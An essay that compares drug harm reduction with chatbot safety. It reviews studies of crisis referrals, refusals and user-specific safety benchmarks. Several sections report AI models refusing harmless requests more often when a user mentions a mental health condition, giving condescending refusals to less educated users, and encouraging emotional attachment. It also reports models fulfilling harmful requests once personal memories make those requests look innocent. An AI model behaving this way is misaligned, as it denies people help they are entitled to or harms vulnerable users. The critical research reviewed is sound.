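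Restrictions can also create the signals that seem to justify them. Suppose a pain patient's doctor retires, and three others turn her away before a fourth agrees to treat her. If two of the three each gave her a week's medication to tide her over, her record now shows several prescribers in a short time, and her NarxCare score goes up. The next pharmacist may mistake her for a drug seeker when she has only had trouble finding a doctor.

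A strict policy also prevents a company from collecting the evidence needed to check it. If the company cuts off everyone its model flags, it can't find out how many of them would have been fine or use that information to train later models. The Department of Veterans Affairs avoided this problem by extending its reviews to different hospitals at random times. A chatbot company could similarly apply a new limit to a random half of the flagged users at first and follow both halves for several months. That would be reasonable for a cap on daily use, since nobody knows its effects, but not for a crisis line, which the company should show to anyone who may need it.

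## Harm reduction for drug users and chatbot users

Harm reduction can work without predicting who is in danger, because it makes an activity safer for everyone who keeps doing it. *Harm Reduction as an Alcohol-Prevention Strategy* (Single, 1996) gives the example of bar glasses that break into fine particles instead of sharp pieces. Customers drink as much as before, but a fight in the bar is less likely to leave someone badly cut.

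### When safer use can backfire

The reasoning behind harm reduction fits in one equation:

total harm = amount of use × average harm per use

Harm reduction is meant to make each use less harmful, whereas a ban is meant to reduce use. Suppose people in a city inject heroin a million times a year and one injection in 20,000 is fatal, so 50 people die. A program that makes each injection 20% less dangerous would reduce deaths to 40. But if people felt safer and injected 25% more often, deaths would return to 50, and any larger increase would lead to more deaths than having no program. In general, a measure that cuts the harm per use by a share *r* leaves total harm unchanged if use rises by *r*/(1 − *r*). That is 11% for a 10% cut but 100% for a 50% cut, so extra use is much less likely to cancel out strong protection than weak protection.

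Bans can backfire too, because people who hide from the police may inject alone and in a hurry. A police crackdown that reduced injections by 20% would also bring deaths down to 40 if nothing else changed, but deaths would not fall at all if each remaining injection became 25% more dangerous.

The equation leaves out any benefit from use, an omission that matters more for a chatbot that comforts lonely people than for street heroin. It also adds up harm across everyone, so the total could fall even as harm to high-need users rises.

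### Syringes and naloxone

HIV and hepatitis C spread when people share needles, and syringe programs supply clean ones. *Effectiveness of needle and syringe Programmes in people who inject drugs* (Fernandes, Cary and colleagues, 2017) summarized 13 reviews covering 133 studies. The most reliable pooled estimate came from ten studies, in which HIV transmission was 34% lower among people who used the programs than among those who used them less or not at all. The 95% interval ran from a 57% reduction to a 1% increase. In the better-quality studies the reduction was 58%, and the interval excluded zero.

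The results for hepatitis C are mixed. One analysis of seven North American studies found a 62% higher risk among program users. Another, of 833 people in the UK, found that those with a clean needle for every injection had about half the odds of infection. The odds were 79% lower among people who also received methadone or a similar drug as treatment.

In the 1990s, studies in Montreal and Vancouver found more new HIV infections among people who used needle exchange programs than among other people who injected drugs. This could be because the programs tend to attract people who are already at high risk. Many program users also injected cocaine, which people inject more often than heroin, and the programs limited how many needles each person could have, so those who injected most often may not have had enough clean needles. After the programs expanded and relaxed these limits, follow-up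 studies found no such increase.

Naloxone can reverse an overdose only if someone nearby has it. *Effectiveness of naloxone distribution in community settings to reduce opioid overdose deaths* (Fischer, Asher and colleagues, 2025) pooled 41 studies of programs that supplied naloxone to ordinary people and police officers. These studies recorded the outcomes of 10,328 uses. When drug users gave the naloxone, 98.3% of the people they treated survived, compared with 95.0% when relatives or other community members gave it and 92.4% when police did. Drug users may do better because they are often in the room when the overdose begins.

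These percentages exaggerate what naloxone achieves, since many people survive an overdose without it. Many programs also learned about an overdose only if the participant came back, such as for a refill, and the typical such program had follow-up data on just 10.5% of participants. Death rates across whole communities are better evidence. Fischer and colleagues cite a Massachusetts study that compared communities with and without a naloxone program. Opioid overdose deaths were 27% lower where a few people had joined a program and 46% lower where many had. This comparison includes any deaths from extra drug use that naloxone encouraged, although the communities may have differed in other ways.

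### Methadone, buprenorphine and prescribed heroin

Methadone and buprenorphine are opioids that doctors prescribe to treat opioid addiction. A steady daily dose prevents withdrawal, so patients have less reason to inject street drugs of unknown strength. *Impact of harm minimization interventions*, an overview of 33 reviews, links this treatment to 50–60% fewer HIV and hepatitis C infections, and syringe programs to 10–40% fewer. Patients are also much less likely to die while in treatment. The first two rows below come from *The effectiveness of substance use interventions for homeless and vulnerably housed persons*, and the third comes from *Mortality during and after specialist alcohol and other drug treatment*, a study of the Australian state of New South Wales.

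| Treatment | Deaths per 1,000 person-years in treatment | Deaths per 1,000 person-years out of treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Methadone | 11.3 | 36.1 |
| Buprenorphine | 4.3 | 9.5 |
| Methadone or similar drugs, New South Wales | 8.4 | 12.1 |

Part of the gap probably reflects who stays in treatment, since a relapse can both make a patient drop out and kill them. The reviewers therefore rated the certainty of the evidence in the first two rows as very low. Another part reflects the danger of stopping treatment. *Methadone vs Buprenorphine-Naloxone in Opioid Overdose Survivors* followed people who had started treatment after an overdose in the past year. Of 5,182 who then stopped, 52 overdosed between the second and fifth day after their last dose, and 14 died. Treatment can protect people only while they stay in it, and most of these patients didn't stay long.

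Methadone fails to reach or keep an estimated 15–25% of the people most severely affected by opioid addiction, according to *A chance to stop and breathe*. Some countries offer them heroin to take under supervision in a clinic. Switzerland has done this since the 1990s, and Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark and Canada followed.

Two Dutch trials, described in *Policy makers ignoring science and scientists ignoring policy*, tested this on people for whom treatment had repeatedly failed. The researchers randomly assigned them to methadone alone or methadone plus heroin for 12 months. A patient counted as responding if their physical, mental or social problems improved substantially.

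| Form of heroin | Responded to methadone plus heroin | Responded to methadone alone |
|---|---|---|
| Injected | 55.5% | 31.2% |
| Inhaled | 49.7% | 26.9% |

Roughly one extra patient responded for every four who were offered heroin, and serious adverse events were about equally common in both groups. When the heroin stopped at the end of the trials, 94 of the 115 patients who had responded to it got worse quickly.

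Heroin clinics also provide counselling and other services. *NAOMI*, a history of the Canadian trial, recounts that in 1999 a World Health Organization panel concluded that nobody could tell whether these services or the heroin had helped Swiss patients. Later trials make the services a less likely explanation. *Substitution treatment for opioid addicts in Germany* describes a trial with 1,032 patients in which both the heroin and methadone groups got special psychosocial support. But patients knew which drug they were getting, and disappointment could have made some of those on methadone do worse.

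These programs offer the highest-risk users more help than others get, whereas dose limits and risk scores often lead doctors to offer them less. *Differential long-term outcomes for voluntary and involuntary transition* reports that people could join the Canadian trial only if they had used opioids for at least five years, injected them daily and tried treatment at least twice. A pharmacist might turn someone away because of the same history. The clinic can safely offer more because its staff know the strength of each dose and can respond to an overdose immediately. But when the trial ended, participants had three months to move to other treatments, most likely methadone, which most of them had already tried. *Yet they failed to do so*, which draws on participants' experiences, reports that they got no support after that.

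### Does protection encourage risk?

People may take more risks when they feel protected. Public health researchers call this risk compensation, and economists call it moral hazard. In *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations*, Doleac and Mukherjee describe two ways naloxone could increase opioid use. People may take larger or more frequent doses because an overdose is less likely to kill them, and people saved by naloxone may keep using opioids. The second effect involves no extra risk-taking, and it would be strange to count a person's survival as a harm.

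Doleac and Mukherjee (2022), in *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime*, compared US states that passed laws at different times to widen access to naloxone. They found more opioid-related emergency visits and thefts after the laws, and no measurable fall in deaths. They attribute this to extra use canceling out the lower risk per use. But emergency visits are a poor measure of use, because a person saved by naloxone may go to hospital instead of dying at home.

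Rees, Sabia and colleagues (2019) reached a different conclusion in *With a Little Help from My Friends*. They studied deaths from 1999 to 2014 and linked the laws to 9–11% fewer opioid deaths, with no rise in recreational use of painkillers. Alexeev (2026), in *A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)*, reports that their study used wrong dates for some laws, internet search data of unverifiable origin and invalid statistical tests. After correcting these problems, Alexeev found no increase in emergency admissions. This reanalysis undermines the evidence for risk compensation but doesn't show that the laws reduced deaths.

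Studies that follow individuals test the idea more directly. *Injection Drug Use Frequency Before and After Take-Home Naloxone Training* (Colledge-Frisby, Rathnayake and colleagues, 2023) compared 189 people in the Australian state of Victoria before and after they were trained to use naloxone and given a supply of it. After adjustment for changes in housing, income, drug treatment and other circumstances, they injected 9% less often after the training, with a confidence interval from 31% less to 20% more. They used opioids while alone about as often as before. In the invented city, even a 20% increase in injecting would be below the 25% needed to cancel out the program's benefit, but it would be enough to cancel out the benefit of a measure that cut the risk by only a tenth.

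Naloxone may cause little risk compensation because it is so unpleasant. It brings on sudden withdrawal, which one drug user interviewed for *Nobody Wants to Be Narcan'd* described as the worst pain he had ever felt. The interviewees denied taking more risks because of naloxone, though some suspected that others might.

Syringe programs may be a stronger case of backfire. The economist Packham found that opening them cut HIV diagnoses by up to 18.2% but increased opioid deaths, especially in rural counties and where programs opened after fentanyl had spread. *Blame Overdoses on Syringe Programs?* (Siegel 2022), a critical commentary, gives the estimated increase in deaths as 21.6%. If these estimates are right, the programs may have done more harm than good in some counties, since an overdose death is worse than an HIV infection, which doctors can treat. But Packham compared counties that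 opened programs between 2009 and 2016 with counties that had none. Officials often open a syringe program because drug use is getting worse, so deaths might have risen faster in those counties anyway.

### Does harm reduction condone the harm?

Another objection is that a government that hands out needles or heroin accepts addiction instead of fighting it. *Harm Reduction*, a critique of such programs, argues that they focus on a few harms, such as infections and fatal overdoses, and ignore the damage that addiction does to users and their families. It also argues that a successful abstinence program would reduce harm more than any existing harm reduction program.

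The critique is right that a program can look good because of what its evaluators chose to count. An evaluation of syringe programs that measured only HIV would have missed the deaths in Packham's data. But the comparison is with a successful abstinence program, and *A chance to stop and breathe* reports that fewer than 30% of patients remain abstinent after a year of such treatment. People without stable housing or family support tend to do worse. A fair comparison would also count overdoses among patients who relapse.

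Harm reduction also doesn't rule out quitting. Many syringe programs refer people to addiction treatment, and someone who survives an overdose can stop using drugs later. Opponents may still object that official help sends the wrong message, even if it saves lives. But they can't easily say that the Dutch heroin trials ignored addiction's wider damage, because the trials measured patients' mental health and social lives as well as their physical health.

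### A refusal as a small ban

For chatbots, a daily time limit reduces the amount of use, while a change in how the chatbot replies can reduce the harm per conversation. Refusals are harder to classify because they are meant to make conversations safer, but they also restrict what help users can get from a chatbot they can still use. Like a larger ban, a refusal may send people elsewhere.

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied chatbot refusals in conversations about mental health. They surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten professionals. They divide the experience of a refusal into five phases: what the user expects beforehand, what triggers the refusal, how the chatbot words it, where it refers the user, and what happens afterwards.

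Problems can arise in each phase. One man felt "like I was losing a friend" when ChatGPT refused to talk about something. When another mentioned that alcohol made him more tired as he got older, the chatbot told him it couldn't give medical advice. A woman felt ashamed when a chatbot described what she had written as inappropriate. Telling people to call a crisis line helped some more than others. The first man later decided that ChatGPT had been right, but he lives ten minutes from a crisis center. The woman was afraid that calling a crisis line could bring the police to her door. Another user turned to Gemini after ChatGPT refused her.

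The professionals mostly defended referrals, because nobody can predict how a distressed person will take a chatbot's advice. But one said that merely giving a phone number could make users feel as if "the AI is hanging up on them." She suggested asking which of two crisis services the person would be more likely to use. The study can't show how often refusals do harm. Only 13 of the users had experienced a refusal while seeking support, and the examples participants rated came mostly from complaints online and in the news.

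Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, propose that abrupt refusals themselves harm users, and call this abrupt refusal secondary harm. They compare such a refusal to a therapist suddenly dropping a patient. Under their alternative, the Compassionate Completion Standard, the chatbot explains its limits before a crisis arises. If it later has to refuse, it acknowledges the person's feelings, explains which rule applies, offers two to four safe options and helps plan the next step.

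Ni and Yang present this as a hypothesis they have not tested. Parts of it could make users more dependent. One sample message invites the user to come back and keep building on what works, which a lonely person might take as a reason to rely on the chatbot more. A long sequence of steps could also delay help in an emergency.

### Testing a kinder refusal

*PSYCHOSAFE* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on requests about suicide and self-harm, sexual crimes, drugs, weapons and violence. Each refusal has four parts: a gentle no, a brief calming or self-help step, a referral to outside help, and a supportive closing. The researchers wrote 14 example replies based on established methods, such as psychological first aid and motivational interviewing, and matched them to 8,019 prompts. They then either gave the language model Qwen 3.5 27B written instructions for this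 approach or trained it on the examples.

Another language model scored the replies to 500 test prompts on whether they refused, used psychological methods, referred the user to outside help and were relevant. With the instructions, the average score rose from 71.9 to 92.0 out of 100. The share of replies with a referral rose from 64.8% to 95.2%. Since the instructions told the model to include most of what was scored, these gains show that it can follow the format but not that users are better off, as Barmina and colleagues acknowledge.

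The instructions also made the model more cautious. On a separate test, it refused 78.5% of unsafe requests, up from 59.0%, but it also refused 24.0% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, up from 13.2%. The trained version refused every unsafe prompt in the main test, but it often gave a generic crisis reply that didn't fit the user's situation, and it sometimes treated a victim as a perpetrator.

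PsychoSafe reduces the harm of being refused, but not the harm of what the user is about to do. Suppose someone who will take heroin tonight asks a chatbot how to inject it. A kind refusal with a phone number for treatment may hurt less than a blunt one, but the person is just as likely to overdose. A harm reduction worker would also tell them not to use alone and to keep naloxone within reach.

### When the user says no to a crisis line

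Many people who receive a crisis number don't call it. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 chatbots from eight companies in 2,550 scripted conversations. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down each suggestion of outside help, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

All the conversations included a referral, nearly always in the first reply. But in at least half of their conversations, eight of the chatbots stopped recommending outside help after the user refused it once. In 27.4% of all conversations, the chatbot was still recommending it after the tenth refusal. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through nearly all ten. In all five cases where the researchers could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer version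 stopped sooner.

Persistence alone is a poor measure of safety. After the change of subject, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in 0.7% of its replies. The four Claude models rarely repeated the referral but asked about safety in almost every reply while the user was declining help. Chatbots that gave up sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, which could discourage a lonely person from looking for anyone else.

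Of 8,818 chatbot replies that urged the user to get help, only 2.0% asked what was stopping them. The woman who feared a visit from the police might accept a call to a friend, but a chatbot would have to ask before it could suggest one. Nepal and colleagues point out that nobody has tested which response leads people to get help. Their simulated user never explained or softened a refusal, though a real person might. The tests also bypassed the companies' apps, which may have extra safeguards.

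The chatbots' first replies were near-perfect, but they may do worse in less explicit conversations. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports on research in which chatbots recognized distress well but often failed to refer users to help. California requires chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services, but a chatbot could meet that requirement in its first reply and never mention outside help again.

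### How chatbots differ from drugs

A chatbot company can change its product, whereas a syringe program has no control over the heroin its clients use. The company can make the chatbot less flattering, have it encourage users to see their friends, or stop it from claiming to need them. These changes reach every user at once, including those who would never call a crisis line. A company that can fix a harmful feature therefore has less excuse for leaving it in place and only adding a warning. But a sudden change can hurt people who are attached to the chatbot, as Replika's users found.

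Companies also have a financial interest in heavy use, whereas a syringe program earns nothing when its clients inject more often, so risk compensation is a more serious concern for chatbots. If a safety update made each hour of conversation 20% less harmful for the man of 30 but led him to talk for two and a half hours a night instead of two, he would be no better off. If he paid by use or saw advertisements, the company would earn more from him, and it could still truthfully advertise safer conversations. To show that this had not happened, it would have to publish how the update affected the time its heaviest users spend, as well as the quality of its replies.

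The safest forms of harm reduction for drugs also rely on people who are present. A nurse in a heroin clinic can see that a patient's breathing has slowed and give naloxone within seconds. If the man of 30 stops typing during a crisis, the chatbot can't tell whether he has fallen asleep, called a friend or hurt himself. It can ask him beforehand whom he would want to call, but this helps only if that person answers.

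## Testing AI models separately for different users

Before a company changes a chatbot, it needs to know whom the change will help and whom it will harm. Most safety tests can't show this. In a typical test, researchers send a model hundreds or thousands of prompts, such as a request for instructions to build a bomb. A judge, usually another AI model, labels each reply safe or unsafe, and the researchers report the share of safe replies as a single score. The judge is given the prompt and the reply but no information about the user.

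Testing a model the same way for all users works for bomb instructions, which are dangerous whoever asks for them, but it works much less well for advice that is safe for most people and dangerous for a few.

### The same dieting advice for two people

Suppose two women ask a chatbot how to lose five kilograms, and it tells both to count calories, stop snacking and weigh themselves every morning. One is healthy and slightly overweight, and for her this is ordinary advice. The other is recovering from anorexia, which she hasn't mentioned. She is trying to stop counting calories and weighing herself every day, and the reply could contribute to a relapse.

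Suppose the reply deserves a safety score of 6 out of 7 when the healthy woman gets it and 2 when the woman with anorexia does. If 3% of the people who ask this question have an eating disorder, the average score is 5.88. A judge who pictures a typical user would give the reply a 6 and miss the problem.

The chatbot could instead ask about the person's weight and any history of eating disorders before suggesting a diet, which would take the healthy woman a few seconds to answer. If it refused to discuss food with anyone who mentioned an eating disorder, it would avoid giving dangerous advice, but the woman with anorexia would get no help planning a proper meal.

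### Counting refusals

*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) called U-SafeBench. The paper defines a user-specific unsafe response as one that is safe for the general population but creates a risk for a particular group of users. In one of its examples, a factual answer about how long a person can go without eating satisfies most people's curiosity but could harm someone with anorexia.

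U-SafeBench has 1,936 pairs of a user profile and a request. Its 157 profiles describe things like medical conditions and criminal records. In 1,507 of the pairs, the request is dangerous for that user and the model should refuse it. In the other 429, the request comes from someone like a healthy adult with no criminal record, and the model should fulfill it. The researchers gave the user profiles directly to 18 models. On average, the models refused only 18.6% of the dangerous requests and fulfilled 81.6% of the harmless ones.

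Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, refusing 63.8% of the dangerous requests, though it also refused about three in ten harmless ones. When the researchers had it list what to avoid with a given user before answering, it refused 83.5% of the dangerous requests and became slightly more helpful. The method helped most other models much less. All 18 models are now old, but the results still show that a good score on a general test can hide poor results for particular users. GPT-4 had scored 99% on one general safety benchmark, while its successor GPT-4o scored 32% on U-SafeBench.

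The scoring has a serious flaw, because a model can pass the dangerous cases only by refusing. For example, if a person with depression asks for help buying margarita ingredients, a model that places the order fails even if it mentions that alcohol can worsen depression. In effect, the test rewards restricting everyone with the same diagnosis. It also measures helpfulness only for users with no relevant condition, so a model that refused everything a depressed person asked for could get a perfect score.

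*Risk and Refusal* (2026) distinguishes refusing to give harmful help from refusing to engage with a person who needs help. People who tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts are usually expressing distress, not asking for a method. A test that counts every refusal as safe would reward a model for ending these conversations. The users and professionals whom Tang and colleagues interviewed wanted chatbots to ask clarifying questions before refusing. One user relied on ChatGPT for spiritual guidance, but it had begun steering the conversation away from religious practices important to the user's well-being.

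### Scoring the same reply with and without the user's profile

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, tested the safety of models' advice instead of their refusals. They used Reddit posts to develop questions about health and money that anyone might ask, and collected replies from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in health care or financial advice wrote profiles of clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client might be poor, chronically ill and isolated. OpenAI's model o3 scored every reply for safety twice on a seven-point scale, once without a client profile and once with one. A score of 5 means safe and 3 means somewhat unsafe.

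| Client's vulnerability | Score without the profile | Score with the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 5 to 6 |
| Medium | 5 | 4 for health, about 5 for finance |
| High | 5 | 3 |

The chatbots knew nothing about the clients, so their replies might have been safer if users had said more about themselves. To test this, the researchers added one, three or five facts about the client to each question. They asked professionals which facts mattered most for safe advice, and asked regular chatbot users which facts they would probably mention. The added facts raised the score for highly vulnerable clients only from 3 to almost 4, which was still about a point below the score from the judge who hadn't seen the profile.

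The professionals and the users chose nearly the same facts. On health questions, their top-five lists had 4.5 facts in common on average. If users do mention the facts they say they would, the remaining gap isn't due to their leaving out what professionals consider most important. Five facts may be too few, or the chatbots may use them poorly.

The judge might also mark down any advice to a person whose profile sounds vulnerable. Kempermann and colleagues did not compare its scores with those of human experts. Researchers could check this by having doctors and financial advisers write replies for the same clients and giving these to the judge. If the experts' replies also scored 3, the problem would lie with the judge and not the chatbots.

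### When knowing the user makes a model less careful

Other tests have found larger gains from giving a model information about the user. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026), eight models that can read images as well as text got higher safety scores on all five measures when they had the user's background. Part of this gain is built into the scoring, because some measures reward a model for referring to the user's situation, which it can't do without that background.

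But personal information can also weaken a model's safeguards. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models memories of harmless conversations about topics such as work and hobbies, then sent them harmful requests from existing safety tests. In one example, a model given a memory of the user's hiking trips treated a harmful request as a question about campfires and answered it in detail. Guo and colleagues call this intent legitimation, meaning that innocent facts about a person make a harmful request look innocent too.

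Their benchmark, PS-Bench, pairs each of five models with each of five memory systems. In all 25 combinations, memories increased the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled. The smallest relative increase was 15.8%, from 23.1% of requests to 26.8%, and the largest was 243.7%, from 9.0% to 30.9%. Harmful replies increased most when the memories matched the subject of the request, for example memories of money trouble and a request about financial crime.

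When the researchers reworded the requests to fit each user's life, the increase was largest for Deborah, a fictional user who had lost close family and friends and relied on the assistant emotionally. It was smallest for Evan, who mostly talked about his daily routine. This suggests that a model could be least careful with the users who confide in it most, but the comparison covers only a few invented people. A short reminder not to let personal information justify an unsafe request cut harmful replies by about 27% on average, though one of the memory systems became noticeably worse at using what it remembered.

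Information about a user can also make a model refuse more harmless tasks. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, gave models harmless tasks to carry out with software tools. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of them when the prompt contained no information about the user and 38.1% when it included a short biography that mentioned a job and hobbies. When the biography also contained the sentence "I have a mental health condition", the model refused 46.0%. Several other models showed smaller increases, and not all of the differences were statistically significant. In a smaller test, mentioning a physical disability or chronic illness did not consistently have the same effect.

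### Worse answers for some users

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), by Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara at MIT, is the best-known study of unequal service. The researchers tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on 1,817 multiple-choice questions, about half on science and half on common misconceptions, and put a short biography of the user before each question. The right answer was the same for everyone, so if a model answered less well for some users, those users were getting worse service.

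All three models answered fewer misconception questions correctly when the biography described someone with little education or weak English. On the science questions, the drop was clearest for Claude, while GPT-4 did not do significantly worse for less educated users. Claude also refused to answer less educated non-native speakers almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.61% with no biography. It sometimes explained that a question seemed to be outside the person's life experience, although it answered the same question correctly for others. The researchers judged 43.7% of its refusals to less educated users to be condescending or mocking.

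The higher refusal rate for these users did not appear in GPT-4 or Llama 3. The biographies were also caricatures, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge, and few people introduce themselves to a chatbot this way. But a model that remembers past conversations could gradually gather the same information.

Later models seem to refuse far less, at least on medical questions. In *HealMed* (2026), which tested nine languages, GPT-4o refused 0.44% of questions overall, with the highest rates in Swahili (1.5%) and Zulu (2.0%). GPT-5.4 refused 0.06%, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. But the test varied the language of the questions, not the information given about the user, so it doesn't show whether a user's biography would still affect refusals.

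A model's response may also depend on how users reveal who they are. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) had two small open-weight models complete sentences from Wikipedia on subjects such as race and religion. The models refused more often when the user said he was Black, but hardly ever when the instruction was in African American English or Singapore English and didn't mention identity. The replies to dialect users were also more negative about the people and groups in the sentences. The study used only one wording for each dialect, so some of the difference may come from that wording.

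A model that answers everyone can still answer some users better than others. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, translated real Chinese prompts into English at different levels of fluency and gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open-weight models. They rated several aspects of fluency on a four-point scale. Replies were 0.04 to 0.14 points better on a five-point scale for each extra point on one aspect. Replies from a model ten times as large were about 0.21 points better. Models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes, but a poorly organized request tended to get a poorly organized reply.

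Some of this gap may be hard to avoid, because the study counted how fully a prompt developed its ideas as part of fluency, and a vague request gives any helper less to work with. A chatbot could still reduce the gap by asking what the person meant. The study covered only the first reply to writing tasks, so users who wrote less fluent prompts might have gotten equally good results with more effort.

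### Changes over repeated use

*When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied how chatbots respond to vulnerable users in real conversations. Users of Replika and Character.AI donated 145 of the conversations, and the others came from 110 people who talked to GPT-4.1 once a week for four weeks. The researchers sorted users' messages into five types, such as distress about an outside event and distress about inner feelings, and chatbots' replies into seven, such as advice and follow-up questions. They then estimated how likely each chatbot was to give each type of reply to each type of message.

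Over the four weeks, GPT-4.1 asked fewer follow-up questions when people were distressed. For inner distress, the chance of a question fell by about 8 percentage points a week. The chance of a reply that set a boundary, referred the person elsewhere or challenged them rose by about 4 points a week, but only 8% of that increase came from challenges. Follow-up questions can help people work through a problem instead of dwelling on it. But GPT-4.1 could remember earlier sessions, so fewer questions may have been needed by the fourth week.

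The researchers also compared users with high and low scores for depression, anxiety and loneliness, and users who were more and less attached to their chatbot. The table shows the main differences in percentage points.

| Chatbot | High-risk users compared with others | Strongly attached users compared with others |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 27 fewer follow-up questions about outside events | 10 more caring replies and 19 less advice when asking for help |
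| Character.AI | No clear difference when distressed | 22 more replies validating feelings about outside events |
| Replika | 26 more follow-up questions about inner distress, 13 less agreement with beliefs | 28 more advice about outside events |

Chu and colleagues conclude that chatbots tend to offer high-risk users less "corrective friction" (questions and pushback) and to accommodate attached users more. The first finding holds for GPT-4.1 but not for Replika, which asked high-risk users more questions and agreed with them less. It is also unclear why extra advice counts as accommodation, since a distressed person may need it. Some groups were very small, one with only 12 Replika conversations, and the researchers call all of these comparisons exploratory.

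*CoMPASS* tests how chatbots respond to users' growing attachment. Claude Sonnet 4 played four users, including a recently widowed retiree and a student, in 800 conversations of up to 12 turns with eight models. In some, the user increasingly treated the chatbot as a person, grew attached to it or relied on it for decisions. In the control conversations, the user did none of these things. Two AI judges rated each reply from 0, for maintaining a boundary, to 3, for actively encouraging the behavior.

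According to the main judge, all but two of the eight models, both Claude models, encouraged the user more when all three behaviors escalated together than in the control conversations. Average scores across all conversations ranged from 0.14 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.99 for one version of Grok. Results varied little across the four characters Claude played, but four are too few to show how models treat high-need users in general. The simulated user also kept escalating after the chatbot resisted, which a real person might not do.

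### What a full report would contain

A differential-impact analysis measures the effects of a model or policy separately for different kinds of people instead of reporting one average. For a chatbot, it would report at least four things for each group:

- **Harm:** how often the model gives a dangerous reply to a request that is risky for that user.
- **Help:** how often it gives a useful reply to a request that it can safely answer.
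- **Wrongful refusal:** how often it refuses a request that it can safely answer.
- **Change over repeated use:** how these rates differ after weeks of conversation.

The table shows part of such a report for an invented update that makes a chatbot more cautious when it learns that a user has an eating disorder. These users make up 2% of all users, and everyone sends the same mix of risky and safe requests. Each cell gives the rate before and after the update.

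| Measure | Users with an eating disorder | Other users | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous replies to risky requests | 30% → 10% | 2% → 2% | 2.6% → 2.2% |
| Useful replies to safe requests | 85% → 55% | 90% → 90% | 89.9% → 89.3% |
| Wrongful refusals of safe requests | 4% → 35% | 2% → 2% | 2.0% → 2.7% |
| Dangerous replies to risky requests after four weeks | 35% → 30% | 2% → 2% | 2.7% → 2.6% |

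After the update, users with an eating disorder get far fewer dangerous replies at first, but most of that protection is gone after four weeks. They also lose a large share of the useful replies. Anyone who saw only the last column would miss this and think the update had made a small improvement with almost no downside. The company could try to keep the protection while reducing the refusals, for example by having the chatbot ask a question first.

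None of the benchmarks above reports all four measures. U-SafeBench leaves out wrongful refusals of high-need users, Kempermann and colleagues tested only single replies, and CoMPASS measures one kind of harm over a single conversation. The tests of ChatGPT for Teens compared replies before and after an update, but only on teenagers' accounts.

Testers can send a model the same request with and without a fact about the user and see both replies, whereas a trial on people never shows how the same person would have fared both with and without the treatment. Small groups are also easier to study, since testers can generate as many prompts as they need. Estimating a harm rate of 10% to within 3 percentage points takes about 400 independent replies per group. But 400 versions of one question would not be enough, because the model might make the same mistake in every reply.

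### From a bad reply to an injured person

Simulated users differ from real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 451 people with 31 AI simulators. The simulators were too cooperative, showed little realistic frustration and gave AI agents higher ratings than people did. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for retail customer-service tasks and found that simulators were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American and Indian English. Neither study involved people in distress, whose behavior may be even harder to imitate. Simulations could therefore be least accurate for some of the groups that a differential-impact analysis is supposed to protect.

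AI judges add another source of error. The two judges in CoMPASS ranked the eight models almost identically, but they reached different conclusions in 10 of 24 comparisons between escalating and control conversations. In seven of these, they disagreed about whether escalation made the model's replies better or worse. According to one judge, the highest-scoring model encouraged attachment 7.1 times as much as the lowest-scoring one, while according to the other it did so 2.4 times as much. A company could therefore use such a test to compare models, but not to decide that a certain score is safe. If clinicians scored a sample of replies for each user group, the company could see whether the judge makes more mistakes with some groups than others.

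Even a perfect judge would measure replies, not what happens to people. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's replies about medicines are wrong, for both healthy and frail users. If a wrong reply injures one in 10,000 healthy users and one in 100 frail users, both groups get the same test score, although frail users suffer 100 times as many injuries per reply. The share of dangerous replies also differs from the fraction negatively affected (FNA), because many people ignore bad advice and some would have been harmed without it.

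A test that scores each reply separately can also miss harm that builds up over many good replies. The man of 30 might get two hours of kind and sensible replies every night and still lose touch with his friends because of the time he spends talking to the model.

Kempermann and colleagues suggest that researchers could use the European Union's Digital Services Act to access real conversations from very large online services. This would reduce the need for simulated users, but a conversation rarely shows what the person did afterwards. To find out, a company would need a long randomized trial that compares the old and new versions of a model and follows people who stop using it.

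## The ethics of weighing gains against harms and deciding for others

Even if trials showed exactly how many users a chatbot helps and harms, the company would still have to decide whether the help justifies the harm, and when that decision should belong to the user instead. A doctor or regulator with equally good evidence about a drug would have to make the same decisions.

### Trades within one life and between lives

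The woman with back pain gets both relief and dependence from her tablets. If the relief matters more to her, it makes up for the dependence. But if a relative became addicted to tablets from her cupboard, her relief would not compensate the relative. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls used this difference to argue against utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much total well-being as possible. He objected that utilitarians treat society like a single person who accepts a loss today for a bigger gain tomorrow, and so fail to "take seriously the distinction between persons".

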